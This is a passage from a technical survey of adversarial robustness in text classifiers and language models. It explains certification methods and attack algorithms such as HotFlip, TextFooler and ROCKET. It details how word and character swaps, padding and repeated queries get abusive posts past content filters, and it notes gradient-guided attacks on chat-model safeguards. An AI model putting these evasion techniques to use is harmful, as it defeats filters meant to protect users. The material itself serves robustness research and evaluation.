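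Replacing a single word can also change the input a lot. A classifier that Jia and colleagues trained in the ordinary way correctly labeled a review negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labeled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". A reviewer could easily have written either word. Random changes to pixels are nearly harmless because each one is tiny and there are very many of them, whereas word changes are larger and fewer.

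Diochnos and colleagues proved a result for discrete inputs, using strings of n bits that are all equally likely. If any classifier is wrong on 1% of these strings, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits per string can raise its error to 50%. For n = 10,000, that is 117 bits, or just over 1% of the string. The errors are farthest from the other strings when they are all strings with unusually few ones, and this case explains the number. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the lowest 1% of strings begin 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A typical string is therefore about 1.17√n flips away from an error.

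The theorem applies no matter how the classifier works. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes the general principle behind such results as concentration of measure, under which most correctly classified inputs lie close to the region of errors when inputs have many dimensions. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) extends the square-root behaviour to inputs whose positions are independent of one another, whatever the probabilities at each position. Words chosen independently would qualify, but words in sentences depend heavily on their neighbours. Diochnos and colleagues say that their results do not cover the distributions behind images, voices and other practical data. The changed string may also be gibberish. Even if the constant 1.17 held for words, the attacker would have to replace five words out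 of 20, which readers might well notice. The theorem makes it plausible that long inputs are hard to protect, but it is little help in judging how robust a classifier is on real text such as a film review.

### Search and certification

When each review has ten versions, testing them all is enough to find the worst-case error of 50%. With 10³¹ versions, nobody can test them all. An attack tries some of them, and any failure it finds counts toward the worst-case error, provided that the version belongs to B(x). The attack may still miss failures among the versions it never tried, so it gives only a lower bound on worst-case error. If a model is wrong on a share e of the unchanged texts and an attack succeeds on a share s of the rest, the worst-case error is at least e + (1 − e)s.

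Huang and colleagues measured how misleading this lower bound can be. They trained small networks to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and allowed up to three keyboard typos per sentence. This limit let them check every possible version of each sentence, although the largest case had more than 1.4 million. They also attacked the networks with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the characters to replace. For one network trained on HotFlip's own output, the attack reduced accuracy only from 79.0% to 74.9%, but checking every version reduced it to 25.8%.

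HotFlip searches for the worst case, but among the failures it missed was "you' ve sern them a million times", with "sern" for "seen". The network classified the original sentence as negative and the misspelled one as positive. Anyone could make this typo, since "e" and "r" are next to each other on the keyboard.

The gap was much smaller for synonyms. A network trained against HotFlip's word substitutions got 76.8% right under attack and 74.6% under the exhaustive check. Each sentence had at most 5,136 versions here, so there were far fewer for the attack to miss. But sets this small are rarely the ones that matter, because an attacker allowed to change more than a few words can soon produce more versions than any computer can check.

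#### How interval bounds work

Certification proves that no allowed version of a given text can cause the model to make an error. A text without such a proof may still have no version that causes an error, so counting all such texts as errors gives an upper bound on worst-case error. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each number inside the network could take.

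The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the method records the lowest and highest value among the original word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the permitted vectors. The method then carries the ranges through the network, one operation at a time, to get a range for the final score. The highest possible weighted sum uses the top of each range that has a positive weight and the bottom of each range that has a negative weight. For a product of two ranges, the extremes are among the four products of their endpoints. If the least favourable end of the final range still gives the correct answer, the network answers all 10³¹ versions correctly.

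The box also contains points that belong to no word, and these can prevent the method from certifying a text even when no allowed substitution changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a word has the vector (0.9, 0.6), its only substitute has (0.5, 0.1), and the classifier subtracts the second number from the first and calls the text positive if the result is above zero. The two words score 0.3 and 0.4, so the text is called positive with either one. But the box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second, so its worst corner, (0.5, 0.6), scores −0.1 and the method cannot certify the text.

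Such slack builds up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network it usually makes the bounds useless. Jia and colleagues therefore put the upper bound on the loss into the training objective:

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the worst-case loss)

The weight κ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the worst case counts. Training started with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. The network could also adjust its word vectors so that the boxes fitted more tightly. Without that adjustment, at most 52.2% of the reviews could be certified.

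Their comparison on IMDB used three versions of a convolutional network, which looks at short stretches of text. They attacked each one with a modified version of GeneticAttack, one of the two synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues later had human judges evaluate. Under attack, the normally trained network classified 7.9% of the reviews correctly. The network trained with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each review, reached 35.2%. The network trained on the interval bounds reached 75.0%.

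Jia and colleagues could certify 74.2% of the reviews for the network trained on the bounds, so its worst-case error lies between 25.0% and 25.8%. For the augmented network they could certify only 0.3%, so its worst-case error lies somewhere between 64.8% and 99.7%. A better attack might lower that network's accuracy well below 35.2%, which would mean the random copies helped much less than they appear to have. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

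#### What the guarantee costs and covers

The network trained on the bounds classified 81% of unchanged reviews correctly, compared with 89% for the normally trained one. A company that expects only ordinary reviews would get about eight more errors per hundred reviews in exchange for protection against rare combinations of synonyms. Jia and colleagues found that the network had trouble fitting even its training data, and that making it larger did not help.

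The guarantee is also only as good as the list of substitutes. Jia and colleagues took theirs largely from GeneticAttack, whose rewordings human judges rated poorly for preserving meaning. They tightened the rules, for example by allowing each word to change only once, so that meanings could not drift through a chain of substitutes. When they followed such chains by grouping words with their neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Even under the tighter rules, some of the permitted versions probably change the sentiment, and a certified classifier will always get those wrong.

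Jones and colleagues found a way to compute the exact worst case for typos. They allowed one typo in every word, which again gives far too many versions to check. Before the text reaches the classifier, a fixed table replaces each word and its typos with a shared code. Most versions of a sentence then become the same few sequences of codes, so a computer can run the classifier on all of them. With BERT as the classifier, the average robust accuracy over six tasks was 71.3%. BERT with a spelling corrector scored 35.3% against a simple attack, so its true robust accuracy is at most that. The table loses some detail, because words that share a typo may have to share a code, such as "at" and "aunt", which can both be mistyped as "aut".

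Interval bounds have not scaled in the same way. Jones and colleagues describe them as vacuous for BERT, which is small by current standards. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) improve on certified training for word substitutions by limiting how steeply a network's output can change and how fast that steepness can vary. They derive their method for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

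Randomized smoothing scales better because it treats the model as a black box. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words or word fragments at random, runs the classifier on many of the shortened copies, counts each answer as a vote and returns the most common one. Two texts that differ in a few words often become identical after the deletions, so their votes cannot differ by much. The votes on one text can therefore be used to calculate how many insertions, deletions and substitutions the answer is guaranteed to survive. This guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses in advance, not with certainty, because the votes are a sample.

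The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not the original classifier, and it counts edits regardless of their meaning. If it covers any single-word substitution, it also covers replacing "amazing" with "awful". When a short review's sentiment depends on that word, the certificate guarantees the same answer for both versions, so the answer is wrong for one of them. A larger certified region is an advantage only when the edits inside it don't change the correct answer.

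### Between the average and the worst case

Two models that behave very differently can both have an average-case error of 1%. One fails on every version of 1% of the texts, and the other fails on 1% of the versions of every text. With the first, a few users can never get a correct answer, while with the second, everybody can try again with a different wording. The worst-case error distinguishes them, at 1% for the first and 100% for the second, but the second figure would still be 100% if that model failed on only one in a billion versions of each text.

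Robey and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores sufficiently rare failures. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an input as an error only if more than that share of its versions fail:

P[ P(f(x′) ≠ y given x) > ρ ]

The inner probability is over random changes to one input, and the outer probability is over the choice of input. This measure equals the worst-case error when ρ = 0 and the set of versions is finite, with each version having some chance of occurring. The sentence with one failing version in a million counts as an error at ρ = 0 but not at ρ = 1%. Robey and colleagues call a model that does well on this measure probabilistically robust.

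A test of the idea used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives the percentage of pictures that three classifiers got right by each measure.

| Training | Unchanged | Average over random noise | Right on at least 99% of the noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
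| On the output of a gradient attack | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Training for probabilistic robustness gave the best result under noise, with almost no loss of accuracy on unchanged pictures, but the worst result under attack. In practice, the measure seems to belong with the average case, although its formula does connect the average and the worst case, as Robey and colleagues say. A failure that occupies a millionth of the possible changes is negligible under random noise, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately, so their rarity offers no protection. A tolerance of 1% therefore describes reliability under random changes and does not mean 99% security against attack.

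Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, describe the opponent in this setting as a "lazy adversary", who picks a distribution of changes and then draws from it without searching. Robey and colleagues had shown that, for some families of classifiers, the relaxed goal takes far fewer examples to learn than worst-case robustness. But Raman and colleagues proved that for every tolerance ρ below 1, there are very simple families for which no number of examples is enough if the learner has to choose a classifier from the family. The sharp cut-off at ρ causes this problem, and measures that change gradually with the share of failing versions avoid it.

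#### Stability of a language model's output

A language model that writes free text doesn't output a single class label, so the three error rates need a rule for deciding which answers are wrong. Some researchers instead measure how much the model's output changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines the two ideas separately. Adversarial robustness is one minus the greatest risk that any permitted attack poses, where risk is the attack's probability of success multiplied by the severity of the damage. Stability depends on how much a small change to the prompt alters the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To measure it, one feeds the model the same reference answer, token by token, after the original prompt and after the altered one, and compares the two sets of probabilities at each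 step. The difference is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Each prompt's score is the largest difference, averaged over the steps, that a small change can cause, and stability is one minus the average score across prompts.

Both definitions therefore contain a worst case, but they differ in what they count as bad. A reworded prompt may shift many probabilities and still lead to an equally good answer, which lowers stability without doing harm. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is perfectly stable. For tasks with discrete answers, Maloyan also measures the share of inputs for which no small change alters the model's decision, and proves that attacks limited to such changes can succeed on at most the remaining share. This is again the inequality between average and worst case, with the attacks as the distribution and the small changes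 as the set.

In a linear model, the effects of random changes to the input cancel out on average. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that random changes to prompts, such as typos or altered formatting, shifted many internal quantities systematically in one direction in language models with about eight billion parameters. Averaging over more changes does not remove such a shift. The shift can push answers across the boundary without any adversary, although in some tasks it pushed them away from the boundary and improved the results.

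Zhou and colleagues corrected for the shift by subtracting an estimate of it inside the model, which helped in some tasks but not others. They also derived a limit on how far the output moves: the systematic shift plus an allowance for random scatter around it. The limit holds with a chosen probability over random changes, so it can support a claim about ordinary typos, but an attacker can choose changes it doesn't cover.

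## What the attacker knows about the model

An attacker has to find a harmful version of a text before submitting it, and how hard that is depends on how much the model gives away. The early work on images assumed an attacker who could read everything inside the network. Most attackers on text see less:

| Access to the target model | What the attacker sees for a film review | How they can choose a change |
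|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Everything, including the gradient | Estimate the effect of every small change at once |
| Scores | "Positive, 99%" | Try a change and check whether the score fell |
| Decisions only | "Positive" | Try changes until the decision flips |
| None | Nothing | Find changes that fool another model and hope that they carry over |

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can see only its scores or decisions. NIST uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, for example of a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "no-box" for attackers with no access to the model. Attackers with the same kind of access may still differ in how many queries they can make or whether they know the training data.

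### Estimating a swap from the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) describes an attack on a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. One item, about the 100th birthday of Soweto township, contained the phrase "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier gave it a 57% probability of being world news. When "mood" became "mooP", the classifier labeled the item science and technology with 95% confidence.

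HotFlip finds such swaps by using the way the classifier represents characters. Each character is a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. Real text only produces zeros and ones, but the network's arithmetic also works for values in between, so a program can compute the gradient of the loss J for every entry in the list. Replacing character a with character b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

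ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Suppose there are only four options for the last letter of "mood", and the gradient of the loss there is −0.4 for "d", 1.3 for "n", 1.1 for "P" and 0.2 for "z". The estimated increase in the loss is 1.3 − (−0.4) = 1.7 for "moon", 1.5 for "mooP" and 0.6 for "mooz". HotFlip excludes swaps that produce another word in the vocabulary, since these are more likely to change the meaning, so it selects "mooP" instead of "moon".

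This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line from the original text to the altered one. The actual loss is curved, so the estimate may be well off, but HotFlip only needs the estimates to rank the swaps roughly correctly.

The gradient greatly reduces the number of times an attacker must run the classifier. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single swaps. An attacker without the gradient would have to run the classifier on each of them, while HotFlip estimates the effect of each from one run and one gradient. To combine several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts at each step and extends each of them. Keeping ten texts and making up to 20 swaps takes roughly 200 runs and 200 gradients, compared with about 2.8 million runs to try every swap at every step.

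Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip change up to 10% of the characters in each text. For more than 90% of the texts, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. It did much better than an attacker who made random character changes and queried the classifier with the results. People sorted the altered texts by topic almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% versus 87.5%).

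The method was far less effective against a classifier that took whole words as input. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. They had the same full access to the model as before, but the set of allowed perturbations was much smaller.

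### Working from scores

An attacker without access to the gradient can still learn which words matter by deleting them. TextFooler removes one word at a time and records how far the score for the correct class falls. Suppose the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which scored 99% positive, drops to 95% without "performance" and to 97% without "actor". These words would get importance scores of 0.04 and 0.02. If deleting a word also changes the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score. If the review scores 40% positive and 60% negative without "perfect", the importance of that word is 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18.

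TextFooler then goes through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the". For each word, it looks up up to 50 near-synonyms, applies its filters for part of speech and meaning, and queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any change the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most and moves to the next word.

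The ranking accounts for most of the attack's success. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When it picked the same share of words at random but still used the scores to choose replacements, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at between two and eight per word. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with GeneticAttack's, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. With TextFooler's original filters, TextFooler's search used an average of 77 queries per film review and succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews, while the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% but needed about 3,200 queries. Under the stricter filters described earlier, the averages were 27 and about 4,400 queries for nearly the same success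 rate. A researcher testing her own model may not mind the extra queries, but an outsider who sends thousands of nearly identical reviews to an online service risks being blocked.

#### Carrying an attack over from another model

An attacker who cannot query the target can attack a different model and submit the altered text to the target. *Is BERT Really Robust?* tested this with long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network. BERT classified 90.2% of them correctly, compared with 90.9% of the unaltered reviews, so these attacks hardly carried over. Attacks carried over more between other pairs of models, with the target's accuracy as low as 74.9%.

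More attacks transferred to other models on a task in which the model judges whether one short sentence follows from another. Sentences altered to fool BERT reduced two other models' accuracy from about 85% to between 54% and 59%. Some of this drop may not be real transfer, because changing one word in such a short sentence, such as "kid" to "girl", can change the correct answer. A good model will then disagree with the old label, whichever model the attacker used.

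Attackers with some access to the target model can improve their chances by imitating it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) describes attackers who collect a model's answers to many queries, train a substitute model on them and attack the substitute, whose gradients they can compute.

### Access helps the search

Worst-case error does not depend on what an attacker knows. If the word "spotless" makes a classifier fail, it does so whether the attacker found it using gradients, the model's output scores or a thesaurus. More access only helps an attacker with limited time get closer to the worst case.

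An attacker can sometimes find the worst case without white-box access. If a sentence has only a few thousand allowed versions, an attacker who sees only the model's decisions can submit them all. White-box access also doesn't guarantee finding the worst case. As the previous section described, HotFlip uses this access but missed most of the typos that an exhaustive check found.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its scores and decisions, and so can run any black-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore states that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. Gilmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to spot faulty tests. They use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a model seems more robust to attackers with more access. In such cases, the white-box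 attack has probably missed perturbations that would have worked.

Gradient masking can make an attack fail even though the model still makes mistakes. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds numbers inside the network. Tiny changes no longer affect the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and HotFlip estimates that every swap has no effect. But swapping a whole letter can still change the rounded values and cause an error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that adapted attacks got around seven of nine defences that had just been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) concludes more generally that a test with one fixed attack is informative only if that attack would find errors when they exist.

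Attackers without gradients can often run a rougher version of the same search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, whereas a white-box attacker would use the gradient to choose which changes to try. It would be strange to call only one attacker's output adversarial, so the definition of an adversarial perturbation shouldn't require white-box access, though such access is often the best tool for finding one.

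### Inputs that depend on the model

A sharper criterion is whether the attacker's procedure depends on the defender's model. Gilmer and colleagues relate this to who goes first. If the attacker must commit to a procedure before the defender builds the model, the defender has a fixed distribution to train on, whereas an attacker who goes second can respond to the model.

Black-box attacks can depend on the model too. TextFooler doesn't read the model's parameters, but it relies on scores computed from them, so its outputs change when the model changes.

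*Is BERT Really Robust?* reports training BERT on film reviews that included successful TextFooler attacks on an earlier copy of the model. TextFooler then attacked the new model and reduced its accuracy to 18.7%, compared with 11.5% for the original. Morris and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 7,382 saved attacks and found no significant gain in robustness.

Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new HotFlip attacks throughout training to keep pace with the changing model. This reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random character changes only reduced it to 95.6%. The rate remained high partly because the training attacks chose all their swaps from a single gradient to save time, whereas the final test used the full beam search.

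Suppose an attacker crafts inputs on a public model and uses them against a target model without ever consulting it. By this criterion, the inputs come from a fixed distribution from the target owner's point of view, even though they are adversarial examples for the public model. The owner can run the same attack, collect the outputs and train on them. The distribution is no longer fixed once the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers.

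#### Attackers with fixed tricks

Someone might misspell every insult in the same way before posting it and never check whether the filter caught it. This person intends to evade the filter, but the misspellings do not depend on the filter. The platform can therefore measure their effect as it would for natural typos, by collecting the misspelled insults and estimating how many get through. Such attacks may be common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, describes blind changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

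An attacker who can see which attempts work can keep altering a post until the filter lets it through, so the post that appears depends on that particular filter even if the set of tricks is fixed. Suppose that each altered post has a 10% chance of getting past the filter and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 18 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Attempts on the same message are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower.

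The same thing happens more slowly when attackers drop tricks that a filter has learned to block. Spammers who never query a filter can still notice that nobody is responding to their advertisements. Their messages may be close to a fixed distribution over a week, but over a year they depend on what the filter has blocked. A company can measure its filter's error on this week's spam by sampling it, but the result may not hold for long. Gilmer and colleagues therefore distinguish defences that only have to adapt to current attacks from those that have to anticipate new ones.

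### What real attackers can see

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case against studying white-box attacks on text. It argues that someone trying to post abuse sees only whether the platform accepts or rejects a message, and that hundreds of queries per message are unrealistic. It also argues that such attackers need to preserve the abusive meaning but not hide their changes, and that few know anything about language processing. Fluency still helps spammers and writers of fake news, according to the paper, but matters less than getting past the filter and preserving the message.

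The program ROCKET imitates such attackers by making simple, visible edits and using only the classifier's decisions. It was compared with five published attacks on BERT classifiers for ten security datasets. On a set of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with an average of 78.5 queries. But DeepWordBug, which also misspells words, succeeded 85.4% of the time with about 22 queries. The table gives success rates in percent for all ten datasets.

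| What the classifier detects | ROCKET | TextFooler | Best of the other four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (tweets) | 72.4 | 10.4 | 85.4 |
| Toxic comments | 64.2 | 12.5 | 57.6 |
| Computer-generated reviews | 97.2 | 18.2 | 94.6 |
| Unverified product reviews | 38.7 | 9.0 | 43.0 |
| Sensitive information, first set | 84.5 | 23.9 | 90.3 |
| Sensitive information, second set | 82.0 | 17.4 | 92.4 |
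| Unreliable news | 7.2 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Satirical news | 4.4 | 2.9 | 30.6 |
| Spam, first set | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Spam, second set | 6.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

ROCKET beat TextFooler on every dataset but had the highest success rate on only four of the ten. Nearly every attack failed on both spam datasets and on unreliable news. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the classifiers' high accuracy, but almost every attack succeeded against the classifier for computer-generated reviews, which was 99.1% accurate on unaltered texts. Length seems a better explanation, because a limited number of edits has less influence on the result when the text is longer. The news and spam texts averaged more than 300 words, while those in the other six datasets averaged about 100 or fewer.

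The comparison with TextFooler is also less fair than it looks, because Chen and colleagues gave every attack access only to the model's decisions, and TextFooler needs scores to rank words by importance. If deleting any single word leaves the decision at "hateful", every word gets an importance of zero and the program has no basis for choosing which word to change first. The other four attacks weren't built for decisions alone either. The result therefore shows that attacks designed for scores do poorly without them, but not that simple edits work better in general.

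Human ratings favour ROCKET more clearly. Annotators scored how well the malicious meaning survived, from 0 to 2. On the two datasets of toxic text, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87, and DeepWordBug 1.03 in the more aggressive setting that achieved the 85.4% success rate. Many of DeepWordBug's successful attacks would thus have been useless to someone trying to insult a reader. BERT-Attack, which had the best success rate on unverified reviews, averaged 0.45 on the two datasets of fake or unverified reviews, compared with ROCKET's 1.78.

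ROCKET preserved the message by leaving much of it unchanged and adding many characters around it. On the tweets, which averaged 14 words, it made about 1,080 single-character edits per message, nearly all of them padding. A platform that knew about the padding could remove it, or generate padded messages and train on them. Chen and colleagues tested a defence designed to undo word substitutions, which reversed 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks on the tweets but only 13% of ROCKET's. They did not test a filter trained on ROCKET's own kinds of edits. Testing one would show how much of the 72.4% came from a fixed distribution of edits and how much from repeated attempts against one model.

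Their evidence on what attackers do includes a handful of altered social-media posts and the experience of senior practitioners, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents three case studies from industry and argues that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples because real attackers use simple tactics. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also see a gap between the threats that academics study and how organisations use AI. Even published "real-world" attacks can be misleading because academics carried out some of them without any malicious purpose, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out.

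### Why test with more access than attackers have?

Carlini and colleagues would accept much of this description of present-day attackers, but they want a defence to withstand future ones too. Attackers have little reason to compute gradients while deliberate misspellings get through, but if a platform blocks the misspellings, those who persist have a reason to try something better. Observing today's attackers therefore doesn't reveal what they would do against a stronger filter. An attack that succeeds completely may also go unrecorded.

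The second reply rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues require this secret to be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. A classifier's parameters make a poor secret by this standard. Replacing them means training a new model, which may make many of the same mistakes, and a substitute trained on the classifier's answers can reproduce part of its behaviour.

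Some models have public parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* credits the open release of models and defences with making white-box tests common in research. Anyone who downloads a model can compute its gradients, and researchers have used gradient-guided search against the safeguards of chat models. If a company adapts a downloadable model and keeps the adapted version private, outsiders have the original parameters but not the final ones. They can find input changes that fool the public version and try them on the private one, but the results may vary as widely as they did for TextFooler.

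The disagreement is narrower than the titles of these papers suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their argument to tests meant to simulate real attackers. They recommend full access to the parameters for developers who use adversarial examples to examine or improve their own models. A platform that wants to know how much abuse will get past its filter this month should imitate attackers who see only the filter's decisions. It should use the parameters, which it already has, to check for weaknesses that a better attacker could find.

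## Natural variation: typos, edits and reworded instructions

Measuring average-case error requires the distribution q of the versions that occur in use. For natural variation, q describes how people mistype, edit and phrase things, and nobody has a complete record of that. Researchers approximate q in four ways, listed from the most to the least authentic.

| How researchers get the changes | Example | What this leaves out |
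|---|---|---|
| Collect errors and edits that people made | Misspellings that Wikipedia editors later corrected | Errors that nobody noticed, and how often each one occurs elsewhere |
| Simulate human behaviour | Slips to a neighbouring key | Causes outside the simulation, such as autocorrect |
| Add random noise | Any letter in place of any other | Which mistakes people are likely to make |
| Have a language model write paraphrases | A question reworded by GPT-4o | The hurried, vague or odd wordings of real users |

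Even collected errors are only partly authentic in most tests. Researchers usually take a misspelling from one text and insert it into another that has a known correct answer, so they must still choose how many errors to insert and where. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that dictation software also introduces errors, by confusing words and misplacing the boundaries between them, and that some of it uses a language model to rewrite the whole request before sending it.

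### Typos

Translation systems of the 2010s handled misspelled text poorly. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested several of them on translating TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. The transcripts contained no natural errors, so Belinkov and Bisk collected misspellings and grammatical slips from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays and made a table of errors for each language. Wherever a word had an entry in the table, they replaced it with one of the listed errors. This changed 41% of the words in French.

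A translation system that represented each French word using its letters scored 42.5 on clean text in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Natural errors reduced its score to 17.4. When Belinkov and Bisk replaced one letter in every word with a letter from a neighbouring key, the score fell to 8.3. The natural errors lowered the score less, but they also affected fewer than half as many words.

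A spelling checker helped only a little. Google Translate scored 43.3 on the clean French text, 16.7 with natural errors, and 21.4 after Google's spelling checker replaced each detected error with its first suggestion. In Czech, the corrections slightly lowered the score. Few people misspell two words in five, as in this test, so the experiment shows that real kinds of error can break a translation system but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

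#### Simulating a typist

A simulation lets researchers set a more realistic rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, present MulTypo, a program that makes typos in 12 languages. At a typo rate of 10%, it makes one typo for every ten words. It first picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word. Next it picks a position, favouring the middle and end of the word, where people make more mistakes. Finally it makes one of four errors:

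- Replacement: a neighbouring key takes the place of the right one.
- Insertion: an extra letter appears.
- Deletion: a letter goes missing.
- Transposition: two adjacent letters change places, but only if different hands type them.

MulTypo could delete a letter, turning "performance" into "perfomance". It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, so it could not turn "place" into "plcae", because the left hand types both "a" and "c". It also doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words, since that could change the correct answer.

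At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a program that made the same four kinds of error but ignored the keyboard layout. On average, English speakers judged 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's 15. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. A third of its English sentences still looked unnatural, perhaps because most of the test sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, which few typists reach.

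Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters on reading, reasoning, maths and translation, adding typos to the questions but not to the instructions. At a typo rate of 10%, models tuned to follow instructions lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their score, depending on the model family and size. Results also varied by language, ranging in English from a 5.6% loss for the Qwen models to a 2.0% gain for the Gemma models, while Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali. Typos did little harm when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, but much more in maths.

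One model, Gemma 3 4B, was also tested with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives its scores on the maths problems.

| Typo rate | Harvested errors | MulTypo | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.3 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 36.2 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| 70% | 16.4 | 38.8 | 12.0 |

Random noise did more damage than harvested errors here, while MulTypo did about as much at a 10% typo rate and less at higher rates. Gemma scored highest with MulTypo's typos in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate, although Zhao and colleagues describe MulTypo as generally falling between the other two. The harvested set may be harder partly because some of its edits replace a word with one that means something else, which isn't a typing error.

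Machine translation also appears to have become more robust to natural errors since 2017. Raising the rate of harvested errors from 10% to 40% lowered Gemma's translation score by a fifth, from 35.2 to 28.1. The French system that Belinkov and Bisk tested lost more than half of its score when a similar share of words changed. The two tests used different texts and languages, so their results can be compared only roughly.

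MulTypo is based on physical keyboards and leaves out autocorrect and touchscreens. It also can't handle Chinese, because people usually type the sound of a word and then choose the characters from a list, which leads to different mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) examines errors made with similar input software for Japanese.

#### Size and accuracy as guides

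Larger models lost a smaller share of their score in the Gemma and OLMo families but not among the Qwen models. *LANTERN* (2026) also found no clear link between size and robustness. On one reasoning test with typos, Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.79%, while some smaller models improved slightly.

Accuracy on clean text doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on sorting requests by what the user wants. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B did. These figures come from a single random set of typos in 500 requests, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Writing everything in lower case had no measurable effect on the models that were already reasonably accurate, and removing punctuation had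 almost none.

### Edits to a source text

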